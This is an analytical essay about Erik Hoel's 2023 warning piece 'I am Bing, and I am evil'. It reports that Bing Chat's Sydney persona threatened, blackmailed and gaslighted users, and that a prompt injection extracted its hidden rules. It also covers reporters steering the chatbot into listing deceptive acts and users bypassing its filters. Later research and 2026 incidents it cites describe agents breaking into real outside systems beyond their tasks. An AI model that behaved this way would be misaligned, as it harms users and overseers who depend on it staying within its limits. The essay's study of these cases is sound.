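# Erik Hoel's essay "I am Bing, and I am evil"

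## What the essay says and what prompted it

The American neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published *I am Bing, and I am evil*, an essay on the dangers of artificial intelligence, in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, on 16 February 2023. The title quotes Microsoft's new search chatbot, which had produced insults and threats in its first days of public use. Hoel took those replies as proof that the companies building advanced AI were releasing unsafe products. He called on the public to panic, protest without violence and force limits on the technology.

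Hoel has a PhD from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and has worked on formalizing scientific theories of consciousness. He has also written a novel, *The Revelations*, and essays for The Atlantic and The New York Times. His scientific training shows only in the essay's passage on whether the chatbot might be sentient, and the rest is polemic.

The chatbot was Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. It ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then hold a conversation. Developers usually shape such a model further by fine-tuning, which means more training on a smaller set of examples. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more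 likely. Such training helps give a chatbot its persona, the consistent character it plays in conversation. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal code name for Bing Chat, and the public soon used it for the chatbot's erratic character. The wider problem of making an AI system act as its makers or users intend is called alignment.

### From the launch to the essay

- 7 February: Microsoft (2023) announces the new Bing and opens a preview.
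- 8 and 9 February: two users get the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, and with them the name Sydney. They do it by prompt injection, which means typing text that overrides what the developer has told the model to do.
- 14 February: Microsoft confirms that the instructions are genuine.
- 15 February: the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, rounds up the strangest replies so far and writes that the new Bing may be "one of the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far. A petition to unplug Bing appears on Change.org.
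- 16 February: The New York Times publishes a reporter's long conversation with the chatbot. Hoel publishes his essay.
- 17 February: Microsoft limits the length of conversations.

The essay seems to have come out on 16 February. Hoel writes that the petition "popped up yesterday", and a list of links under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a post about the petition from 15 February. The earliest reader comments on the essay date from 16 February. A week later, in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, Hoel recalled that his essay had come out on the same day as the Times transcript.

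Hoel was prompted by users' reports of threats, which he also recalled staying up late to read the night before. The essay draws on screenshots, mostly from the Bing forum on Reddit, and never mentions the Times conversation. Hoel was therefore writing before Microsoft had restricted the chatbot and before he could know which model it used. He passed on a rumour that it was GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and by May Microsoft (2023) was naming GPT-4 in its own announcements.

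### The argument

Hoel begins with the history of threats to humanity as a whole, which he calls species-level threats. For most of history, he argues, people had no reason to think about the fate of the species, because nations and peoples were busy fighting one another. That changed with the atom bomb. His example is Kyoto, which the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had removed from the list of targets because its loss would be a loss to the whole world. Climate change was the next such threat. Hoel grades the human response to both as "solid Ds", which is poor but passing. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, nobody has used one in war since 1945, and on his reading of the projections, collective action has brought the likely warming by 2100 down to around 3°C. He takes from this history only the premise that collective action can reduce a species-level threat without solving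 it.

The third threat is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Hoel says that AGI "is here", if only in "extremely beta form". His evidence is that language models already beat the average person on sets of reasoning questions and pass graduate exams. That is thin support for the claim that AGI has arrived, and Hoel is inconsistent about it, calling the model behind Bing an AGI in one paragraph and a "proto-AGI" further down. But his argument requires only that a handful of companies are trying to build AGI and are getting closer.

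The essay's main points are that recent AIs are not safe, that some people are panicking, and that more people should be. Three headings outline these points, each completing the sentence above it.

Hoel supports his opening heading with screenshots of the chatbot Sydney. In one, it orders a user to obey because "I am your master". In another, it declines to say whether it would permanently incapacitate a person to stop a prompt injection attack. Sydney had named the evil AI from the video game *Portal* as the character it most related to, and Hoel offers the title line, "I am Bing, and I am evil", as an example of how well it could "play the part", which suggests the line was more role-play than sincere admission. He adds in a footnote that he could not verify the screenshots and that one or two might be hoaxes, but that enough would remain to justify the essay.

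To explain how a rude chatbot could endanger humanity, Hoel imagines a "Sydney 5.0" that gets loose and copies itself a million times. He also brings up recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code and gets smarter with each round, though he declines to vouch for it. He argues that early fears about nuclear weapons and the climate also featured runaway feedback, such as a bomb that sets fire to the atmosphere, and that both threats were real whether or not those scenarios proved correct.

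Hoel then notes that nine human species existed 300,000 years ago and only ours is left, most likely because our ancestors killed or outcompeted the others. Advanced AI would be a new rival with none of our DNA. He concludes that companies "don't get to decide if we have competitors as a species" and that the public and governments should decide, slowly and with plenty of red tape. This argument doesn't depend on Sydney's behaviour, since a perfectly courteous Bing Chat would have come from the same companies and could have led to the same rivals. The screenshots add a reason to distrust the companies' judgement.

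Hoel's remedy begins with containment, which means keeping advanced AI limited to a few actors whom governments can regulate, as with nuclear weapons. He thinks this is feasible because the leading models cost so much. He cites the administration budget of DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, which grew from £780 million to £1,254 million in 2021. He also draws on George Orwell's 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb", which argues that a weapon as expensive as a battleship stays in few hands, while one as cheap as an alarm clock does not. In a footnote, he predicts that costs will keep rising, partly because regulation will add to them. The essay does not consider open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. These models are the obvious difficulty for containment, because people can use them without paying to train them.

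Hoel prefers political activism to treating AI alignment as an engineering problem. He has little patience for the engineering approach, which he compares to wording a wish so carefully that a genie cannot twist it. He argues that someone who understood the danger of climate change in 1970 was right to become an activist even though they had no workable plan. He concludes that "you don't need a plan. You just need to panic." He disliked seeing climate protesters throw soup at a van Gogh, but he recommends throwing it at OpenAI's doors and in Microsoft's lobby. Whether such stunts help depends on how a movement's more extreme members affect support for its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Hoel assumes the effect is favourable, at least if protesters don't target paintings. In a footnote, he rules out violence as immoral and useless. One of the first commenters, a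 former federal regulator, agreed that it was time to panic but wanted people to push for better controls instead of throwing things.

The passage on sentience also belongs to this practical part. Hoel asks whether a 5% or 1% chance that Sydney is conscious would be low enough for Microsoft to decently start and end a thousand copies a minute. He counts such doubts, like the disputes over chatbots' political opinions, as useful sources of outrage. He never asserts that Sydney is conscious, and a week later he wrote on The Intrinsic Perspective that language models are "probably not conscious".

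### Three claims about Sydney

Readers easily run together three things that the essay says about Sydney, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

Hoel accuses Microsoft of not caring whether Bing Chat was safe. To support this, he would need to know what the company had learned before the launch and what it did about it, and he knows neither. Screenshots of bad replies show how the release turned out, but they are weak evidence of motive.

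Hoel also compares Sydney to Loab to show how little people know about what an AI model contains. Loab was a "demon" that turned up in an AI image generator in 2022. When people used her image as a prompt for new images, the results became more and more horrific, and nobody had noticed this corner of the model before its release. Hoel thinks that Sydney has such corners too, and that a future AGI might do terrible harm because a prompt happened to lead into one.

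The accusation and the comparison are slightly at odds. If nobody could have found the behaviour in advance, Microsoft's fault was releasing something it did not understand, rather than ignoring a known defect. That may be just as bad, but it needs a different remedy. In his follow-up, Hoel leans towards the accusation. He says he already knew that current AIs could behave like this, but had not expected Microsoft to release one.

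Hoel's remaining claim is a forecast about Sydney's successors, since he says Sydney itself lacks "the coherence and intelligence" to be a global threat. The screenshots alone cannot establish this forecast. It also assumes that AI will keep getting more capable and that developers will keep failing to find and remove hidden behaviour. The first commenter under the essay objected that a model that has learned from human conversation will produce drama, and that this implies neither intention nor agency. Hoel partly anticipates this objection in the essay when he asks whether Sydney is just a "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a program that strings likely words together, and then whether it matters. It may not matter for the forecast, since a system can do damage without meaning to. Hoel was more guarded in his replies to readers a week later. He granted that some of the concerns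 might prove unfounded and that timelines were "totally unclear", but he still thought the size of the risk made the worry worthwhile.

### The Altman quotation

Hoel relies on one remark to show that the builders of AI share his fear. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hoel presents the remark as a result of "breakneck progress" that has left these builders "no longer sanguine", but he doesn't say when Altman made it.

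Altman's remark dates from June 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He made it at an Airbnb conference, where Mike Curtis, one of the company's vice presidents, interviewed him on stage. Weinberger (2015) reported it in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a looser version of his words, which includes "sort of", and treats the line as a joke. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, calls it "at least partially in jest".

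So the quotation cannot show that recent progress had frightened anyone. But there was real concern behind the joke. In the same interview, Altman said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety, as Galef (2015) noted within days in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints two earnest pieces he wrote that year, the first on why people should be afraid of machine intelligence.

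Hoel could have quoted a more recent remark by Altman, who told an audience in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, five weeks before the essay, that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). That remark describes the worst outcome but not its likelihood. This matters because Hoel's first footnote takes Altman to admit that AGI will "likely destroy the world", and only the 2015 joke supports the word "likely". The footnote also compares Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a man gambling with other people's stakes because the expected winnings look large.

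### The Butlerian Jihad

The essay ends by inviting readers to join the "Butlerian Jihad". The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), where it refers to an ancient revolt against thinking machines. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* quotes the commandment that came out of the revolt: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." An article in Plough explains that the name alludes to Samuel Butler, whose satire *Erewhon* (1872) discusses machines at length.

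Hoel had used the phrase before, in "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI" (30 June 2021), whose subtitle proposed a ban on AI research by "treating it like human-animal hybrids". His objection then was chiefly moral. In a line that a reader quoted under Hoel's essay, he called strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, "immoral in and of itself", because its owners could hardly use it except as a slave. A company would have to show that its system was specialised, could not pass certain general tests and was not conscious in the way humans are. The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”* that the only way to learn what an AI cannot do is to build it and try, and that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. The 2023 essay avoids the objection about consciousness, because people can ask what chance of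 sentience is acceptable without having a test for it.

By then Hoel had changed his mind about how far AI had come. In 2021 he judged that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of the time, was not yet strong AI, though such systems might be getting close. In the comments under the earlier essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, he hoped that AI safety would receive as much attention as nuclear weapons and climate change "eventually, perhaps decades from now". By 2023 he wanted people to panic immediately. His main objection was now danger rather than immorality, and instead of a ban with conditions he called more generally for AI to be slowed down or limited, with the details to follow. He still thought this was possible for the reason he had given readers of the 2021 essay, that only the really big technology companies would have the computing power and expertise to train the largest systems, so governments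 could regulate them.

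## What Sydney's behaviour shows about control

A chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a threat means little without that context. In four of the best-known Sydney conversations, users provoked the hostility to very different degrees.

### Four conversations

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, was one of the two users who had extracted the chatbot's hidden rules, and he had posted them on Twitter. A few days later he told it his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. He also asked which mattered more, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and found his posts. It replied that he was a potential threat and that "my rules are more important than not harming you". He got the second statement with a single question, although it was a leading one that supplied both options.

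Much of the reply reworked the hidden rules, which Willison reprints, in what reads as an offended tone. The most famous line is "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The same sentence makes an exception for requests for harmful content, and the next lists the responses the rules prescribe: a disclaimer, a harmless summary of search results, or a similar but harmless task.

The dispute over the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* began when a Reddit user asked the chatbot where it was showing. Fortune (2023) reports that the user was asking about the English town of Blackpool. The chatbot gave the date as 12 February 2023 and then said that the film's release in December 2022 was still in the future. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, complained that the user was wasting its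 time, demanded an apology and offered a button for admitting the mistake. The user had stayed polite and had not asked for role-play. Of the four cases, this one supports Hoel most, because the user did nothing to provoke the hostility other than correct the chatbot about the date.

The philosopher Seth Lazar filmed the chatbot telling him that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then the message vanished from the screen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the week's cases in *AI #1*, describes the video but not what Lazar had typed beforehand, so it is hard to judge how far Lazar had steered the conversation. Either way, the deletion suggests that Microsoft had a filter that could remove a message after the chatbot had started to display it.

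Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and did a good deal of steering:

- He began with its name, its rules and how it felt about them. Then he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", a hidden dark side, and asked what the chatbot's would be like. It answered that its shadow self would want to be human.
- He asked what destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self. The chatbot wrote a list, which disappeared. He asked again, hypothetically, and got a list that included spreading misinformation and deceiving users into dangerous acts. He pressed further, and another answer disappeared.
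- The chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and asked to end the conversation. He switched to easier questions and assured it that he was its friend.
- He asked for a secret it had told nobody. After some stalling, it declared that it loved him. He said he was married, and it kept insisting that he was unhappy and loved it instead.

Roose asked for the dark fantasies, so they are weak evidence of what the chatbot would have written unprompted. The declaration of love is different because, although he had invited a confession of some kind, he hadn't suggested that one and couldn't get the chatbot to drop the subject.

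Only Roose's conversation was published as a full transcript. The others reached the public as screenshots or a short video. Willison first thought the *Avatar* screenshots looked like a prank, but he decided they were probably real because they matched other reports and the user's posting history looked ordinary. Journalists also got similar results. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

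Selective posting is a bigger problem than forgery, because people share the strange conversations and not the ordinary ones. Some users also practised bringing out Sydney. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, compared it to a video game in which the player has to learn how to "unlock" Sydney, and found that a web search tended to bring back ordinary Bing. The screenshots are therefore good evidence that Microsoft's product could behave like this, but they don't show how often it did.

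The line in Hoel's title is even harder to assess. Willison's round-up does not include it and its origin is unclear, so it is impossible to tell whether the user had asked the chatbot to play a villain.

### Two explanations

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft attributed the trouble to very long chats. It wrote that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions. The model also tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see the problem, because it took "a lot of prompting".

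This account fits Roose's two-hour conversation well enough, but not the case of von Hagen, who got his answer from one question. It also explains the *Avatar* dispute poorly, because the user's tone was mild and the hostile replies had started by about the user's eighth message.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed a fuller explanation in a comment that *AI #1* reprints of why Sydney was so unlike ChatGPT, even though both came from the same supplier. He argued that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned in a hurry, on sample dialogues and without RLHF.

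1. OpenAI and Microsoft were allies that shared as little as possible. Microsoft had probably received a trained model, without the data and code that OpenAI had used to turn its own model into ChatGPT.
2. Microsoft said that the model was more powerful than ChatGPT but would not say what it was. Sydney's habit of repeating itself resembled the behaviour of a large model straight from its first training, before anyone has given it a settled manner.
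3. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to release the product before Google announced a rival. That left little time for anything except quick fine-tuning.
4. A model that has only imitated good conversations has had no practice at recovering from bad ones. Each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one sulky answer makes the next more likely, and errors build up.
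5. Web search added unpredictable text to the conversation. Once people had written about Sydney, that text could include reports of its own behaviour.

The *Avatar* dispute illustrates the fourth step. The chatbot made one mistake about dates, and every later reply defended it. Von Hagen's case illustrates the fifth, since the search found his posts about the rules. In another case, a user gave the chatbot a link to Willison's article, and it replied that Willison had made up the whole conversation.

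On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that users of the new Bing had already been using an early version of the model (GeekWire, 2023). His statement does not settle whether Microsoft had skipped RLHF. Willison had independently guessed that it had, because the hidden rules looked like an attempt to produce good behaviour by describing it. But a model can have both ChatGPT-style training and written rules, so the rules alone are weak evidence that Microsoft skipped RLHF.

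### Inability or neglect

Later reporting shows some of what Microsoft had learned before the launch. Hoel could not have known this when he wrote the essay, and most of it reflects badly on the company.

On 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude new Bing chatbot. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found in the complaint the same arguing and gaslighting that had since become famous. The chatbot had told the user that "I do not learn or change from your feedback" and had described a fictional battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. Microsoft had been testing chatbots under the name Sydney in India since 2020, so it isn't certain which model this user met. Still, the complaint counts against web search as the main cause of the behaviour, because in November 2022 there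 was no press coverage of Sydney for the chatbot to find. It also complicates Branwen's explanation that Microsoft was in a hurry, because the company had over two months between the complaint and the launch.

One forum post doesn't show that anyone in charge had read it, but evidence about Microsoft's decisions came out later. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. They found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board the two companies had set up to review such releases.

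A month later Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the same test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". This is close to Hoel's reason for raising the alarm about Sydney, though Campbell was less alarmed than he was.

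OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about Bing itself. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* relays the story from The Wall Street Journal. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, gives a fuller version, in which OpenAI warned of the dangers of using its technology "without training it more". OpenAI feared that Bing would give inaccurate or unhinged replies, and it went on to give both. The warning also gives some support to Branwen's guess that training was rushed. Nadella, however, told Wired that Microsoft had held the model back while it did a lot of work on a "safety harness", and that some problems only show up when the public uses a product.

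Microsoft tried to control Sydney with rules telling it to be positive and avoid controversy, and it had some means of deleting bad messages. But it didn't try hard enough, or for long enough, given what others had told it. The best evidence is ChatGPT, which had been public since the end of November and, Willison noted, had produced nothing like Sydney's range of bizarre replies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed the guardrails that OpenAI had managed to build. Because Microsoft left a better method unused, Sydney's behaviour does not show that control is impossible.

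Microsoft's response supports the same reading up to a point. By 17 February it had limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day, and the chatbot ended any conversation about itself. Fortune reported on 22 February that the chatbot was politely declining technical questions it would have answered a week earlier. Microsoft soon allowed six exchanges and added a setting for more precise or more creative replies. It said it intended to raise the limit further, and eventually raised it to 30. The hostile conversations mostly stopped, largely because Microsoft kept people out of the situations in which Sydney appeared. Some users still found ways to bring the character back, and in February 2024 the chatbot, by then called Copilot, was in the news again for threatening people. Microsoft blamed deliberate attempts to get around its filters.

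Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Sydney to contrast AI with ordinary software in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the fault to some part of the code and correct it. Microsoft could not do this when Sydney threatened reporters, because no line of code caused the threats. Soares says developers understand the process that adjusts a model's trillions of numbers, but not how the finished numbers produce a conversation or a threat.

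Soares is right that there is no line of code to blame, but that doesn't settle whether developers can find and fix the cause, and research since 2025 has given mixed answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humans, though nobody had trained it to say so. This supports Soares, and Hoel's suspicion that models contain hidden corners, because a small change in one area shifted the model's whole persona.

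Other researchers have had some success locating such shifts. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) compared a model's internal activity when it displayed a trait such as malice with its activity when it didn't. The difference gave the researchers a direction inside the model that they could monitor, and push against, during training or conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) measured how far models drift from their normal helpful character. Drift was common when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature, and von Hagen and Roose had both asked Sydney about itself. Limiting how far the model's internal activity could move reduced the drift. These experiments used other, mostly smaller models, so we can't learn from them what went wrong inside Sydney. They do make Soares's "can't figure out exactly why" seem too absolute, at least for persona,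 although developers in 2023 had no comparable tools.

### Threatening words and harmful acts

Even if Microsoft had no control over Sydney's persona, that may not have mattered much. Rohit Krishnan, a commenter, attributed Sydney's drama to its human training data. Willison similarly attributed the chatbot's distress over its missing memories to a model that had absorbed "far too much schlocky science fiction". This explanation of Sydney's style is convincing, but it is less reassuring about danger because it leaves open what a model that imitates people will do when it can act.

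John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the LessWrong post that had collected the screenshots that a model can write about killing someone without planning to, because its words need not correspond to anything real. In his view, evidence of danger would be output that causes harm or is aimed at causing it. Most of the Sydney material doesn't meet this standard. According to Sydney's hidden rules, its actions were "limited to the chat box". It could search the web, but it had no means of carrying out its threats to hack Lazar or report von Hagen to the authorities. There is also no reason to believe its claim that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams.

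Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, built a broader argument on this limitation in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He did not mention Hoel, and his main target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI. Smith listed ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and asked how language models could bring each one about. He argued that they could only talk, and only when prompted. They could persuade people to do terrible things, as cults and despots already do, or explain how to make weapons, as a good search engine could. They could not deal with a bank unless "that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

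This does not answer Hoel, because his forecast was about Sydney's successors. A reader of Smith's post made the same complaint about its treatment of AI safety researchers in general. Companies later built and trained models to operate other software. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years later, Smith still thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023, but he is now much more worried. He writes that he had overlooked the fact that code is a language too, so a model that can "only talk" can also write programs and run them with little human help.

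By then Wentworth's standard had also become easier to meet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic classed the behaviour as misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything. OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

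These were actions with effects outside a chat window. They bear out Hoel's forecast that companies would build more capable systems without first being able to rule out dangerous behaviour. The misconfiguration also fits his complaint that the companies are careless, since a person had left open a connection that should have been closed. Selection bias remains a problem. In 2023 users picked the most startling conversations, and in 2026 the companies decide which incidents to disclose, so neither collection can show how often such behaviour occurs.

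The incidents give less support to Hoel's choice of evidence. Anthropic's explanation is that the models took their assignment too far, and it involves no grudge or hostile character. Krishnan was therefore right to treat Sydney's temper as a poor guide to intention, but the later systems got into other people's computers even without malice. By Wentworth's distinction, if threatening words are weak evidence of harmful acts, polite words are also weak evidence of safe ones, so someone who judged the 2026 models by their manners would have worried about the wrong thing.

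These cases also don't amount to the runaway "Sydney 5.0" that Hoel imagined. Smith is more alarmed than he was, but he still thinks a machine takeover is some way off, because AI will need people to do its physical work for years. His greatest fear is that a terrorist will use AI to design viruses and have automated laboratories produce them. In that scenario the model does what its user wants, which is almost the opposite of how Sydney treated the man who wanted to see *Avatar*.

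## Whether nuclear weapons, climate change and extinct humans are good comparisons

Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence about how dangerous later AI systems will be or whether anyone can restrain them. Hoel addresses both questions with historical comparisons. He uses nuclear weapons to argue that governments can contain AI, climate change to argue that clumsy collective action is still worth taking, and extinct human species to argue that AI is a threat.

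Hoel discussed the comparisons again with the economist Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast EconTalk, in *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), recorded on 6 March and released on 3 April. Roberts, until then a sceptic, said Hoel was the first person to alarm him about AI, but he also questioned Hoel on some of the weak points.

### Nuclear weapons

Hoel thinks containment can work for AI, as it has for nuclear weapons, because both are so expensive. This is true only if the cost limits who has the technology, not just who develops it first.

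In *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell complained that the newspapers had neglected the most urgent question about the new weapon, which was how hard it was to make. According to one rumour, any "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might soon be able to build one, but President Truman's remarks suggested that it took an industrial effort only three or four countries could manage. Orwell thought these countries would probably agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another.

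Hoel takes comfort from this, but Orwell did not. His general rule was that expensive weapons, such as tanks and battleships, tend to produce despotism, while cheap ones, such as muskets and rifles, give ordinary people a chance. He expected the great powers to threaten countries that could not retaliate, and he feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". Hoel quotes a passage that mentions the police state but does not discuss that point. On EconTalk he called the concentration of AI "a good thing" because it makes regulation easier. That may well be true, but by Orwell's rule concentration also makes the owners stronger, which sits uneasily with Hoel's complaint in the essay about how much a few companies get to decide.

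Hoel's main figure for the cost of AI is the 61% rise in DeepMind's administration budget in 2021. That figure covers the whole company, so it shows that a leading laboratory is expensive to run, but not what any one model costs. He told Roberts that a top researcher was said to cost as much as an NFL quarterback. He also thought that three to ten companies mattered, probably not including start-ups, and that North Korea lacked the capacity.

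An early reader of the essay on The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that nearly all the cost is in the training. Anyone who has the finished parameters can run a copy cheaply on normal servers, which "does not bode well for the nuclear bomb analogy". Hoel's argument depends on the costs of "training, maintaining, and running" AI all staying high. But he also imagined Sydney 5.0 copying itself a million times, which isn't possible with physical weapons such as battleships.

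Current prices support the reader's point. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Hoel put the cost of training a leading model in the "millions". At 50 cents an hour, $1 million pays for two million hours of coding, a year's work for a thousand full-time programmers.

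The cheaper model may be somewhat worse. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. A full run cost $2.07 on the open-weight GLM-5 and $20.68 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 15% higher.

These prices are for using somebody else's servers, and anyone who wants a private copy has to supply the hardware. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which is far too much for a laptop. Running the model takes a set of expensive servers, which a great many organisations could afford but Orwell's lonely lunatic could not. Its maker, Moonshot, is also a start-up.

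Hoel's prediction that costs would keep rising was half right. Building the leading models does cost more and more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, although that money pays for running models as well as training them. Over the same years, the price of any given level of ability has dropped, so it now costs less to use what the leaders had a year or two ago. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models by their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

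Nor do the leaders stay ahead for long. Researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose makers keep the parameters to themselves:

- In general ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An Epoch AI estimate from before then was three months.
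- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
- In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the figure in his title, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

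For comparison, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Hoel underestimated how willing companies would be to release their models. He told Roberts that Facebook had lent a language model to some researchers, one of whom had put it on the forum 4chan, and he predicted that Facebook would not "release another model". Facebook's parent company, Meta, at first fought to have the copies taken down. Then, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts, it released Llama 2 for anyone to download on 18 July 2023, less than five months after the interview. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025.

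The battleship comparison still holds for building the most capable model in the world. The former federal regulator who wanted better controls suggested automated checks at the big training clusters, since nobody can train a leading model without one. This is still sensible, but on recent figures such checks would control a given level of ability for only a few months. After that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a release is irreversible. Websites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but its developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded or make anyone install a safety fix. Users can also remove its guardrails.

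Governments could forbid future releases, but more than one would have to do so. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would not stop the supply.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. As Hoel remarked to Roberts, the bomb has been tolerable because its owners don't use it. AI companies, however, make their money by getting as many people as possible to use their products, so a rule for AI would have to limit what the products can do. Hoel suggested a large test of mental abilities and an agreement not to build anything that beats every human on every part of the test. Roberts teased him for being naive, because a company could train its model to do badly on the test. Roberts also noted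 that countries seem to have stopped making ever bigger bombs, but he did not know how anyone would enforce a similar limit on AI. Hoel conceded that the test would not be enough without public pressure and other measures.

### Climate change

Hoel takes his figure of about 3°C of warming by 2100 from a 2020 article in Nature, and he also gives a range of 3°C to 5°C, which he attributes to the UN. He adds that the lower figure depends on lasting political will and on countries meeting their targets, so part of the success he points to had not happened yet.

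A more basic difficulty is that Hoel's grade of "D" makes sense only if partial success is possible. It is possible with climate change, because the damage increases with warming and 3°C is better than 5°C. If the danger from AI is also a matter of degree, with more fraud or break-ins as control gets worse, then Hoel's grading works reasonably well there too. But he is mainly worried about human extinction, and an effort that fails to prevent extinction can't be counted as a partial success.

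One of Hoel's readers objected that climate change is not an existential risk. An existential risk is one that would destroy the entire species, and the reader thought that even the most extreme warming would be a lesser catastrophe. Hoel says only that climate change "has the potential" to be existential. If the reader is right, the record on climate change cannot show that people are able to muddle through an existential threat.

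The other reader thought AI had "a worse China problem than climate change". Countries would have to coordinate, which is already hard, and a single mistake by any one of them could be fatal, whereas one country's excess emissions only add to the total. The same reader pointed out that decades of nuclear containment were possible only because atomic explosions did not set fire to the atmosphere, as some people once feared they might. Similarly, people can muddle through with AI only if it does not "very quickly" turn into a rogue superintelligence. The reader did not take this as a reason for passivity, but thought people might need a good deal of luck.

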